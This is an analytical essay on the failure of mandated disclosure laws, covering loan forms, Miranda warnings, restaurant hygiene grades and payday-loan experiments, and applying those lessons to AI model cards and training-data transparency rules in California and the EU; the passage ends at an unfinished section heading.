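# The failure of mandated disclosure and its lesson for AI transparency rules

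## Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument and the reading tests behind it

Mandated disclosure is a legal requirement that one party give another standard information to help them make a decision. Lenders must state interest rates and fees. Doctors must explain a treatment's risks and alternatives. American police must recite a suspect's rights, known as the Miranda warning, before questioning. The party that gives the information is the discloser, and the party it is meant to help is the disclosee. Lawmakers now apply the same technique to artificial intelligence when they require developers to publish test results, summaries of training data or safety reports, so the record of older disclosure laws can help show what the newer ones can achieve.

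The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in a 2010 draft of *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure mandates chronically miss their purpose and that the reasons lie in the technique itself. The final article appeared in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review in 2011, and their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* followed in 2014.

### The technique they attack

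A mortgage closing, the meeting at which a home buyer signs the loan, shows how far mandated disclosure can go. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a short post about the book, Ben-Shahar (2014) says that borrowers receive at least 50 forms, which together easily exceed a hundred pages. Various statutes require these forms, and each one alerts the borrower to another aspect of the deal, such as insurance, tax, privacy or fraud. The borrower may go through a closing two or three times in a lifetime, while the lender's staff do it every day.

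Ben-Shahar and Schneider study disclosures meant to help a novice who faces an unfamiliar, complex and consequential choice and must deal with a specialist. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred mandates of this kind, covering pawnshops, dog breeders, art dealers and driving schools for traffic offenders. They left out most securities regulation because its intended readers and actual users are largely experts.

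Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to a regulatory method in which a lawmaker decides in advance what a disclosee needs to know and orders the discloser to provide it. This claim is narrower than their titles suggest. They do not deny that information can help people decide, and they accept that anyone who regularly makes the same decision becomes good at it. The strength of their objection varies. In the published article, which they reissued in Russian in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosures, part 3* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2017), they describe mandates as failing regularly but not inevitably. By 2014 Ben-Shahar was writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". The evidence they collected fits the article's earlier wording better.

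### A long chain of conditions

A disclosure improves a decision only if the lawmaker, the discloser and the disclosee each do their part. The lawmaker has to identify a real problem, judge correctly that disclosure suits it, choose the right content and word the duty so that the discloser can follow it. The discloser has to work out what the duty covers, gather the data and present them usefully, sometimes against its own interest. The disclosee then has to notice the information, read it, understand it, remember it and use it to make a better choice.

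Ben-Shahar and Schneider's most detailed example is the Clery Act, an American law that makes roughly 6,600 colleges publish yearly crime statistics. It grew out of campus tragedies, including the rape and murder of a student in her dormitory. Colleges must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, so a robbery with five victims counts as one crime, and campus police struggle with the categories. One expert who audits colleges said she had never found a campus in full compliance. The reports give total crimes, not rates, so a large, safe campus can look worse than a small, dangerous one. A college also looks worse if it encourages students to report crimes. One official who visited dormitories on delivery day found trash cans full of the reports. Nearly all of this comes from one press article, so it illustrates how disclosure can fail but doesn't measure how often it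 does.

Disclosure can fail before anyone has a chance to misread it, because disclosers do not always supply the required information. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosures, part 1–2* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2017) cites a study by Braddock and colleagues of conversations in which doctors and patients made decisions. Only 9% of the decisions met the researchers' criteria for complete informed decision making, because the doctors had not supplied the information. European law requires every medicine package to include a leaflet that covers all adverse effects in terms a patient can follow, yet 40% of the leaflets in one study did not indicate how likely any adverse effect was. Some disclosers cannot comply even when they try. According to one legal scholar, the Federal Reserve's regulation on loan disclosures became so intricate that the Federal Reserve's own pamphlets on how to comply with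 it violated it.

A calculation with invented numbers, which is not in the article, shows why the length of the chain matters. Suppose that success takes six steps:

1. The lawmaker picks a real problem.
2. The lawmaker picks the right content.
3. The discloser carries out the mandate properly.
4. The disclosee notices and reads the result.
5. The disclosee understands it.
6. The disclosee uses it well.

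If each step has a 70% chance of succeeding and the steps are independent, the chance that all six succeed is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Raising every step to 90% increases that chance to only about 53%.

The calculation overstates Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case by treating the steps as independent. A person with the schooling to understand a loan form is probably also more likely to read it, and that correlation raises the overall success rate above 12%. It also concentrates the successes among people with more education, which is one of the harms they allege. A mandate also doesn't have to succeed with everybody. If the lawmaker and the discloser have both done their work, and each of the last three steps succeeds 70% of the time, about a third of the people who receive the disclosure are still better off. Whether that justifies the mandate depends on the stakes and on how much the disclosure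 costs.

### Why lawmakers keep choosing it

Mandated disclosure remains popular even though it often fails. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's explanation starts with what they call trouble stories, about the family that lost its house, the patient who died or the customer who was cheated. These stories create pressure only for more regulation, because nobody campaigns over a harm that did not happen.

Disclosure relieves that pressure and arouses little political opposition. It needs almost no public money, and the expense appears to fall on the party blamed for the problem. Believers in free markets like that it leaves prices and products alone, and believers in personal autonomy like that it leaves the choice with the individual. Those who must disclose seldom fight hard against it, since they prefer it to stricter rules. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, the model for later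 consumer-credit disclosure, by 92 votes to none.

When borrowers get into trouble despite disclosures, reformers conclude that the form needed better wording or another item, rather than that disclosure failed as a method. As a result, mandates grow and rarely shrink. The subprime mortgage market already had many disclosures when it collapsed, and Congress responded in part by requiring lenders to disclose a new version of the cost of credit three days before the deal.

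### Decision aversion and the accumulation problem

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that even people who can read a form well often show decision aversion, meaning they do not want to make the decisions that disclosure is meant to improve. In a study by Ende and colleagues, patients' desire for information averaged 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, but their desire to make their own medical decisions averaged only 33. Older and sicker patients wanted to make the decisions least. The pattern is similar for financial decisions. In a 2005 survey, only 42% of workers said that they or their spouse had tried to calculate how much they needed to save for retirement.

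The patients' scores also give some support to disclosure, though. People who rate their wish for information at 80 do want to know things, perhaps for reasons other than deciding, such as reassurance or a check on the doctor. Decision aversion counts against disclosure as an aid to choice, but much less against disclosure for those other purposes.

Earlier critics had noticed overload, where a single document holds too much. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's more original contribution is the accumulation problem, where each disclosure may be readable alone but nobody can attend to all of them together. They illustrate it with Chris Consumer, an invented man who tries to read every disclosure he meets in one day. He reads the warning on the toaster cord, the tow-truck company's terms, 3,350 words of conditions on a newspaper's website and a pharmacy's 2,023-word privacy notice, then falls asleep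 over his mortgage papers.

Chris is satire, but the institutional point is serious. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's essay in The Regulatory Review, makes it most clearly by arguing that lawmakers treat public attention as a common pasture. Each new mandate takes a little attention from the others, but no lawmaker bears that loss, and no single agency has the power to reduce the number of mandates. A regulator can carefully weigh the costs and benefits of its own form and still miss this effect. Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not measure how much attention one more form takes from the rest, so the size of the problem remains a matter of judgement, though its direction seems hard to dispute.

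### Why simplification does not rescue it

People usually respond to complaints about fine print by proposing to write it better. The annual percentage rate (APR) is the hardest test of that proposal because it is a summary score, which reduces a disclosure to one grade, number or rating. It gives borrowers a uniform yearly measure of what credit costs. Congress debated the law behind the APR for eight years, and the law's supporters largely got the bill they wanted.

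Borrowers did become more aware of APRs, but a leading study found that as their knowledge of the APR rose, their knowledge of the finance charge in dollars fell. Most apparently thought the rate applied to the original loan amount, when it applies to a balance that shrinks with every repayment. On a $1,200 loan at 10%, repaid in twelve equal monthly instalments, a borrower who makes this mistake expects to pay $120 in interest, but the true figure is about $66. Lee and Hogarth (1999) found that 90% of consumers misunderstood the relationship between a lender's quoted interest rate and the APR. Many borrowers, the authors add, ask only whether they can afford the monthly payment, which makes the APR irrelevant to them.

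These results show that people cannot explain an APR, but they may still be able to use one. A borrower who picks the lower of two APRs on otherwise similar loans may do well without knowing how either was calculated. Researchers would have to watch borrowers choose loans to find out whether they can use the number.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also have a general reason for doubting plain language. Technical words express complex ideas briefly, so a writer who avoids them needs many more words, and the document gets longer. One attempt to simplify the Miranda warning put several of its components into a single 32-word sentence. Ordinary words can also mislead. Under European Union guidelines, medicine leaflets used "common" for side effects that occur in 1–10% of people taking the drug. Patients took the word to mean about 45% on average, and doctors about 25%.

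Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves report two results that favor simplification. Economists at the US Federal Trade Commission found that mortgage forms could be made considerably simpler and that borrowers would understand them better. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later produced an improved mortgage form that scored well in its tests. Ben-Shahar replies that the improved form is one of at least 50 at the closing. This case against simplification depends heavily on the accumulation of disclosures, so it is strong when people receive many together but much weaker when they receive one short, well-tested statement at the moment of choice.

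### Tests of reading and understanding

Ben-Shahar and Schneider surveyed existing studies from many fields rather than running their own experiments. They did not follow the fixed search and selection rules of a systematic review. Three of the studies are especially important, and each tests a different step in how disclosure is supposed to work.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen studied whether shoppers read the licence terms of software sold online. In the 2009 version of their study, about 1 shopper in 1,000 opened the terms when the seller made them available before purchase, and the median visit to the page lasted 29 seconds. The terms averaged more than 2,000 words. Ben-Shahar and Schneider estimate that a person can read fewer than 150 words in that time, or about 7% of the document. In a cruder trial, the software site PCpitstop promised $1,000 in its licence agreement to any user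 who responded. The first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

This is good evidence about reading because it records what people did rather than what they said in a survey. It does not show what the non-readers lost. A shopper who assumes that all sellers use similar terms, and who could not bargain over them anyway, loses little by skipping the page.

The Miranda warning is a useful test of whether people understand a disclosure, because it is short and the listener has strong reason to pay attention. The psychologist Richard Rogers (2008) reported a test in which detainees heard the warning's provisions one at a time and paraphrased each immediately. The share who showed good comprehension was 38.5% for provisions worded below a sixth-grade reading level and 20.5% for those at an eighth- to tenth-grade level. Even at the easier level, only 6.8% accurately recalled that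 a court-appointed lawyer would be free.

The test makes remembering easier because people retell the warning immediately, and real suspects are under more strain. But it also demands verbal skill, and a person who cannot paraphrase a right may still recognise it. Test format can change the results considerably. In studies of informed consent, patients recall about a third of the basic information when the questions are open-ended and about half when they are multiple-choice. The percentages also lack a comparison with detainees who heard no warning, so they measure how much people failed to understand, not how much the warning taught them. Comprehension was nearly twice as high for the easier wording, which counts against Ben-Shahar and Schneider's pessimism about plain language, although the easier provisions may also have dealt with easier ideas.

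Even people who read well can misjudge a disclosure because they lack background knowledge. In the 1960s, FBI agents questioned Yale staff and students about a protest against the military draft, politely and in the suspects' own homes. All the suspects waived their rights, and regretted it once someone had explained what the waiver meant. They had understood the words but didn't know what a lawyer would have done for them.

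Mark Hall and colleagues (2002) made a thorough effort to teach patients how their health plans paid doctors, since some payment methods can reward a doctor for giving less care. They mailed patients the information, then telephoned, tested them with simple quiz questions and repeated whatever they had not learned. The patients' knowledge rose greatly, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions correctly.

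Ben-Shahar and Schneider treat this as proof that even heroic effort disappoints. An equally fair reading is that the effort partly worked, but took more than an ordinary doctor or insurer could put into every disclosure. Which reading is right depends on the standard of success. *TMI?*, a review of the book by the legal scholar Ryan Bubb, points out that Ben-Shahar and Schneider measure mandates against an ideal of full disclosure, in which people receive everything they need to make a well-informed decision. A score below half fails that standard, but it is still an improvement on what the same patients knew beforehand.

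All three studies measure only what the information's intended beneficiaries read or knew. A mandate could fail all three tests and still do good if having to publish made disclosers behave better, or if other people read the documents.

### Harms, intermediaries and the remedy

Useless disclosures might still be harmless. The authors think not, and their list of harms is long:

- Mandated text crowds out better information, as when a doctor spends on privacy notices the minutes that a patient needed for learning how to take a medicine.
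- The cost of compliance is largely fixed, so it weighs most on small firms and new entrants. Vocational schools in some states must report as many as twenty statistics, whatever their size.
- A formally correct disclosure can protect a bad contract, because courts are readier to strike out an oppressive term that the seller had hidden.
- People with education and money use disclosures best, while everyone pays for them.
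- A lawmaker who has passed a disclosure rule feels that the job is done and drops the harder reforms.

For most of these, the authors offer a mechanism and an example but don't estimate the size. Some direct costs are on record. Johns Hopkins Hospital, for example, spent $114,528 setting up its programme under a law that makes hospitals tell patients about living wills and similar documents. The suggestion that advisers feel free to give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest was partly speculation, by the authors' own account of the research.

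The most important objection draws on economists' argument that a minority of careful readers can discipline a market, because a seller who cannot tell them apart from other customers must offer everyone decent terms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the "agency" benefit and doubt it for several reasons. If there were enough careful readers, sellers would volunteer the information without a mandate. People who read fine print are also untypical, and what suits them may not suit others. Sellers can even give careful readers better terms than other customers. The cable company Comcast let customers escape its compulsory arbitration clause if they gave notice within 30 days, an offer that only a reader of the fine print would discover.

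Ben-Shahar and Schneider give much less space to professional intermediaries (journalists, researchers, rating bodies, competitors or regulators who read disclosures and act on them or pass on the result). Their draft has one paragraph on consumer watchdogs. In it they argue that watchdogs can obtain the information without a mandate and often rely on their own product tests and customers' feedback, and that the watchdogs' reports may be no easier to read than the disclosures. The later essay in The Regulatory Review contains the stronger claim that intermediaries are substitutes for mandated disclosure and do not need it for their work.

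This part of the argument has the least support. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite no study for it, and in the draft they say several times only that the benefit is "not clear". It is persuasive for blenders and hotels, which a watchdog can buy or visit, but much less so for facts that only the discloser holds and no outsider can test for, such as those in a company's internal records. It also seems at odds with their decision to leave out securities disclosures because experts use them.

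In the 2010 draft, Ben-Shahar and Schneider declined to offer a replacement for mandated disclosure, but they pointed to several things that might help in particular cases: customer ratings, expert advice, sensible defaults that people can opt out of, and bans on the worst practices. The book went further. Bubb describes its remedy as abandoning mandatory disclosure, or at least adopting a presumption against it, so that anyone who proposes a new mandate would have to show why it should work where others have not. Schneider told Legal News, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, that the vast majority of existing mandates should go too, and compared them to bleeding as a treatment for disease. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that a tool that does not work needs no replacement. A presumption against mandates would still allow exceptions, and the 2010 draft had already named a likely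 one, the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants post in their windows.

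## Studies of whether disclosure changes behaviour, and the critics' case

A restaurant owner who expects to post a C grade in the window has a reason to clean the kitchen, even if most diners ignore the grade. Tests of what people read or understand cannot detect that effect, so researchers have to study how buyers and sellers behaved after a disclosure appeared.

*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (Craswell, 2013) centres its critique of Ben-Shahar and Schneider on this point. Craswell calls a disclosure static if it helps people choose among the products already on sale, and dynamic if it gives sellers a reason to improve what they offer. A mandate may aim at both and achieve only one. Craswell agrees with roughly 85% of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, but objects that they never state what would count as success. If a disclosure improves the decisions of 14% of consumers, someone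 still has to decide whether that is worth its cost, and any disclosure can be judged a success or a failure depending on how high the standard is set.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

The best-known evidence that disclosure can change sellers' behaviour comes from Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post their health inspection results on a grade card in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had already been visiting restaurants for years, so the only change was that restaurants had to display the results.

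*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. It also reported that restaurants' revenue, which had not responded to hygiene scores before, became about 5% higher with an A than with a B.

The hospital result mattered most because the higher scores could have come from lenient marking rather than cleaner kitchens. Inspectors might have marked more leniently once a low grade could hurt a business, but that would not have made fewer people sick. Jin and Leslie also argued that diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall in illness, so the restaurants themselves must have improved.

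Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates the paper identified. The three researchers had accepted the result themselves until they began planning a randomised trial of grading for Seattle and the surrounding county. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that they would have had trouble detecting even a 20% fall. They wondered how the Los Angeles study had found such a clear fall, so they re-examined the data.

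Jin and Leslie had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended these to cover 1983–2009 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before grading. Investigators traced much of it to contamination at one large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. Salmonella accounted for 61% of the foodborne admissions in the original data, so the end of the outbreak could easily be mistaken for an effect of the grades. Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, yet its salmonella rate followed almost the same path as Los Angeles's.

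| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County (grades from January 1998) | Orange County (no grades) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which applies the original analysis to places where the policy did not change. They treated the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated fall in foodborne admissions there was roughly a quarter, about the same as the estimate for Los Angeles.

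They also found a fault in the model. The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders that grades should not affect. A design of this kind, called triple differences, estimates the effect as

(change in foodborne illness in LA − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in LA − change elsewhere).

With the rest of southern California as the comparison, this gives (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09), or about zero. The changes are measured in logarithms, which are close to percentages for small changes. Jin and Leslie's model left out a term and so gave both kinds of illness the same trend in the comparison region. Foodborne illness was falling there while other digestive illness was rising, so the shared trend of −0.05 fit neither. The gap between the two trends therefore appeared as an effect of the grades,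 estimated at −0.28.

Correcting the model did not by itself remove the effect. The corrected estimate for 1995–1999 was still −0.20 where display was mandatory, compared with the rest of California. It lost statistical significance only when Ho and colleagues changed the comparison region to southern California or added campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, to the list of illnesses.

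Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title that their conclusion still holds. They found that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles may have led to improvements in neighbouring counties too, for instance if a restaurant chain raised its standards across the region.

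The outbreak is a better explanation. Salmonella was already falling in both counties before grading began, and in 1998 it fell by 41% in Orange County compared with 20% in Los Angeles. If the fall in Orange County were a spillover from grading in Los Angeles, the effect would have to be twice as strong there as in Los Angeles itself. Ho and colleagues also tested for regional spillovers and found none that were significant. Their corrected estimate for mandatory display compared with the rest of the south is zero, but its margin of error is consistent with a fall of up to about 18%, so they did not show that grades do nothing. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. Diners may well have responded to the cards, but without the hospital result, lenient marking is again a possible explanation for the higher scores.

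Jin and Leslie also found that the estimated effects were almost as large in cities in the county that were slow to adopt the rule, where restaurants received a card but could choose whether to show it. Perhaps it was enough to issue an official grade in a standard format, because restaurants with good grades would choose to display them. Jin and Leslie warn, though, that owners may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

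Grades can also fail because of the inspections behind them. In a 2012 study that Bubb discusses, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and that a New York restaurant's score in one year did little to predict its later scores. Neither city showed a health benefit. Bubb asked in 2015 what Los Angeles had done better, but the 2019 reanalysis makes it doubtful that the city had.

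Diners do seem to respond to hygiene scores they see while choosing a restaurant. San Francisco had collected such scores but needed an intermediary to show them to people at that point. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2018) worked with the city and the review site Yelp to study scores posted on restaurants' Yelp pages. Posting reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A prominent alert, shown only for restaurants with poor conditions and high-risk violations, reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which is the dynamic effect Craswell describes. Purchase intentions may not match where people actually ate, and Dai and Luca did not measure illness.

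### Calories, salad dressing and heart surgery

Two of the better results for mandated disclosure come from food labels. Bollinger and colleagues (2011), whose study Bubb cites, found that posting calories at Starbucks reduced the average calories per transaction by 6%. Customers' knowledge of calorie counts did not measurably improve, so the disclosure would have failed a comprehension test. But more customers mentioned calories, health or nutrition when they explained their purchase. Customers also bought fewer calories on later visits to Starbucks stores that did not post calorie counts.

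Ben-Shahar and Schneider replied in 2015, in The Regulatory Review's *Response to Disclosurites*, that people order slightly less from a calorie-labelled menu and then eat more between meals. They also doubt that food labels help less literate shoppers, who need help most. The first objection is a serious one for the Starbucks result, because calories per transaction don't measure what the customer ate later that day.

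Mathios (2000) studied salad dressing sales before and after a 1990 law made nutrition labels compulsory in the United States. Before the mandate, makers of low-fat dressings had usually labelled them voluntarily, while makers of high-fat dressings had not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once the labels appeared. Buyers apparently had not treated a missing label as a bad sign, although economic theory predicts that they would, which would make a mandate unnecessary. The result is awkward for Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that sellers would volunteer information if enough customers cared about it, because buyers responded to information that makers of high-fat dressings had usually not volunteered.

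Sellers can also respond to disclosure in harmful ways. Report cards on heart surgery publish how well each hospital's patients fare, and a hospital can improve its figures by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. In their review of earlier work, Ho and colleagues note that Dranove and colleagues (2003) concluded that the cards reduced social welfare because hospitals selected their patients. The cards would still pass a crude test of whether disclosers respond, because hospitals did change their conduct. Whether the response helps or harms depends on whether the discloser can improve the published number without improving what it is supposed to measure.

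Other summary scores have had weaker effects. Ho and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Werner and colleagues in which report cards led patients to choose better-rated nursing homes, but only to a "minimal" degree. Figlio and Lucas (2004) found that grades for schools affected nearby house prices at first, but lost much of their influence because they fluctuated too much from year to year.

### Two controlled experiments

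Whenever a study measures the effect of a new law, something else may have changed at the same time. This problem discredited the Los Angeles hospital result. Experiments avoid it by assigning disclosures at random. Two such experiments reached opposite results.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the usual advice for making privacy notices clearer. They commissioned an online survey, presented as research into treatments for sexually transmitted diseases, that asked intimate questions about risky sex. Before the questions, respondents saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice, ranging from one that followed every recommended practice, such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable type, to one that followed none. A control group saw a blank screen instead. The clearer notices had little or no effect on what people understood,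 what they expected their rights to be or how much they revealed.

According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the plainest version of the policy stated that the researchers would sell people's answers and give them to insurance companies. Respondents said they were pleased with the policy, and so did the people who had seen a blank screen. Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such notices are useless. So he and Chilton circulated a draft of their paper before collecting the data, to reassure readers who might suspect bias.

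Careless reading may explain part of this, but another experiment suggests it doesn't explain all of it. Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, gave Americans short extracts from real privacy policies, some vague and some explicit. Many people read them closely, yet the explicit wording made no measurable difference to their views. Many believed they had authorised practices they found highly intrusive, even when the text was too vague to show that they had. They seem to have relied on what they already assumed companies were allowed to do.

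Ben-Shahar (2017) told a congressional hearing that, according to his research, simplified privacy disclosures would have no effect on consumers or on the companies that collect their data. The experiment supports the claim about consumers, at least for people who were already taking a survey and had no competing survey to choose instead. It did not include companies, so it could not show whether a firm would drop an embarrassing practice rather than describe it plainly.

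The second experiment concerned payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Borrowers who cannot repay often roll the loan over and pay the fee again. Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, worked with a national chain of lenders to print short messages on the envelopes that held customers' cash. One message compared the total dollar fees on a loan renewed over several pay periods with the fees on other forms of credit. Another compared APRs, and another showed how long borrowers typically take to repay.

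The message in dollars reduced payday borrowing by 11% over the following four months. J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports the reductions in dollars. Compared with customers who received none of the messages, borrowing per pay cycle fell by $55 (23%) with the dollar message, $38 (16%) with the APR message and $28 (12%) with the repayment message. Even the APR, which borrowers are known to misunderstand, appears to have helped when it came with a comparison.

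Eleven percent is a modest effect, though cheap to achieve, and Bertrand and Morse take no position on whether better disclosure is an adequate remedy for payday borrowing. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out a more serious limitation, which is that the experiment held the lenders' behaviour constant. This lender had agreed to the messages. A mandate would have to work even if lenders trained their clerks to explain the messages away or redesigned their fees to look better.

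The payday message gave people a single fact about their own money, in familiar units, just as they took out a kind of loan they might soon need again. The privacy notices described what strangers might do with data at some unspecified time, and offered no price or alternative to compare. These differences probably matter more than the quality of the writing, although no single experiment has tested them side by side.

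### Whether to presume against disclosure

Most critics accept much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence but dispute their conclusions. Schwarcz (2014), in *Ben-Shahar & Schneider Symposium Part IX*, is typical, agreeing with them that mandates have repeatedly failed to improve decisions but finding them too pessimistic about modernised disclosure. In the same online symposium, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014), in *Ben-Shahar & Schneider Symposium, Finale*, accepted their critics' summary of their thesis, that mandated disclosure cannot be fixed and does more harm than good. In a milder reply in 2015, they allowed that not every disclosure fails, but argued that the major failures dwarf the "few modest successes".

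Nobody has a reliable count of what share of disclosure mandates succeed. Fung, Graham and Weil reached a much more favourable verdict in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, which drew on eighteen case studies. They closely examined the effectiveness of eight policies and judged six moderately or highly effective. They argue that people act on new information only if it is useful to them, easy to understand and compatible with how they already make the choice. Their model of good design was restaurant grading, for which they relied on the Los Angeles evidence. Bubb doubts that three-quarters of all mandates work, with good reason, since Fung, Graham and Weil selected the eight cases. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider did not draw a random sample either. Craswell points out that their article mentions "moderate successes", particularly among rating systems, without describing them.

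Bubb's own criticism is that disclosure can work on fast, intuitive thinking, which psychologists call System 1, as well as on slow, deliberate thinking, or System 2. Most mandates address System 2, and Bubb agrees that these often fail because people rarely deliberate over a form. But a photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet can work without careful reading. Huang and colleagues (2014) estimated that picture warnings reduced smoking prevalence in Canada by between 12% and 20%. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main argument, that people do not read or deliberate, hardly applies to such warnings.

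But Bubb does not think this justifies using disclosure as a gentle alternative to regulation. To test supporters' frequent claim that picture warnings correct mistaken beliefs, Bubb used survey data in which smokers estimated how many of every 100 smokers die of a smoking-related disease. The true figure is about 50, and only 41.5% of smokers guessed too low. A frightening picture raises everybody's estimate, so it does not make most smokers' estimates more accurate and can make them less accurate. The warnings work by steering people, and a government that steers people needs to know what they ought to choose. If it knows that, a ban or a product standard will often work better.

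Bubb rejects both enthusiasm for disclosure and a presumption against it, and wants regulators to test each mandate against the alternatives. He expects this would lead to the repeal of many existing mandates. In practice, his position is closer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's than it sounds, because under both, regulators should follow good evidence where it exists. The two positions differ when such evidence is missing, which is usually the case. Bubb notes, for example, that the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its fuel-economy labels without any field test.

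Ben-Shahar and Schneider can object to case-by-case testing because disclosures accumulate and lawmakers tend to add to mandates rather than repeal them. The restaurant dispute gives another reason for caution, which neither side had in 2015. A careful study in a leading journal persuaded cities around the world, and no one published a re-examination of its main health finding for more than fifteen years. But a presumption against disclosure would also have blocked the salad-dressing labels, for which no such evidence existed until the mandate was in force. A temporary mandate with a planned evaluation would avoid both mistakes, but only if the legislature were willing to let it lapse.

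Radin (2014), in *Less Than I Wanted To Know*, argues that many mandates exist because firms exploit their freedom to write their own fine print, and that the weaknesses that stop people from using official disclosures also stop them from understanding a firm's terms. Radin asks whether people who receive bad terms would be left on their own if the mandates were removed. In *Defending Disclosure*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Eric Orts adds that the book does not clearly separate mandated disclosures from terms that firms write for themselves. Apple's lawyers wrote most of the enormous scroll of iTunes conditions that the book pictures, and they did so to protect Apple. The software licences that shoppers skipped in the study by Bakos and colleagues were also largely firms' own terms.

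Radin observes that the authors did not treat her question as part of their project. They have answered it only in general terms, by saying that lawmakers should replace disclosure with methods that address the problem directly. Her argument is a good reason to keep mandates until those methods exist, but a weaker reason to rely on mandates, because a customer who cannot understand a harmful term gets little protection from a second document about it. Banning the term would protect that customer better.

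Orts also lists disclosures that seem to work, including energy-efficiency labels, company accounts, greenhouse-gas reports and tax returns. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that several of these fall outside their argument. When a firm reports its emissions to an environmental agency, or a bank reports its capital to the Federal Reserve, the government is collecting what it needs to regulate, not helping a customer choose. The reply is fair, but it limits their conclusion, because we can infer little about documents written for regulators from evidence that borrowers and patients cannot use the ones written for them.

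## Model cards, training-data summaries and AI labels

The AI disclosures most like loan forms and medicine leaflets are those written for users, buyers and the people whose work developers train on. A model card describes an AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. A training-data summary describes the data used to train the model. An AI label or notice tells people that a machine wrote a message or that they are talking to one.

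In the 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that each model come with a short standard document called a model card. A typical card names the developer, lists suitable and unsuitable uses, describes the data and reports how well the model performs, ideally with separate results for groups such as women and men. Most developers publish cards voluntarily, but some jurisdictions now require training-data summaries and AI notices by law.

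*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the older research on disclosure to these new rules. Its co-author Daniel Ho also led the re-examination of the Los Angeles restaurant grades. The paper describes three gaps: the required information may not serve the stated goal (the specification gap), may go unchecked (the enforcement gap), and may change nothing even if it is accurate (the impact gap).

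### The duties now in force

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) lists 12 categories of required information, including the data's sources, their intellectual property status and whether they contain personal information. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model.

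A California Assembly committee made the usual argument for mandated disclosure in support of AB 2013, that people could not make informed purchases without knowing what data an AI product was built on. Shen and colleagues trace how lawmakers weakened the bill in response to industry groups' objections that it endangered trade secrets. Developers must now give "a high-level summary" of the data instead of "a description", and they may state the number of data points as a general range.

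xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in federal court in 2025 to block the law, arguing that it destroys trade secrets and compels speech. The company also argued that the law never makes clear what consumers would do with the information, so competitors would be the real beneficiaries. In October 2026 Morrison Foerster's lawyers were still advising companies on how to comply.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a training-data summary on a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market before then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Article 50 of the Act also requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and the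 Act set August 2026 as the starting date for that duty. California has had a narrower law against undisclosed bots since 2019.

### What an author can find out

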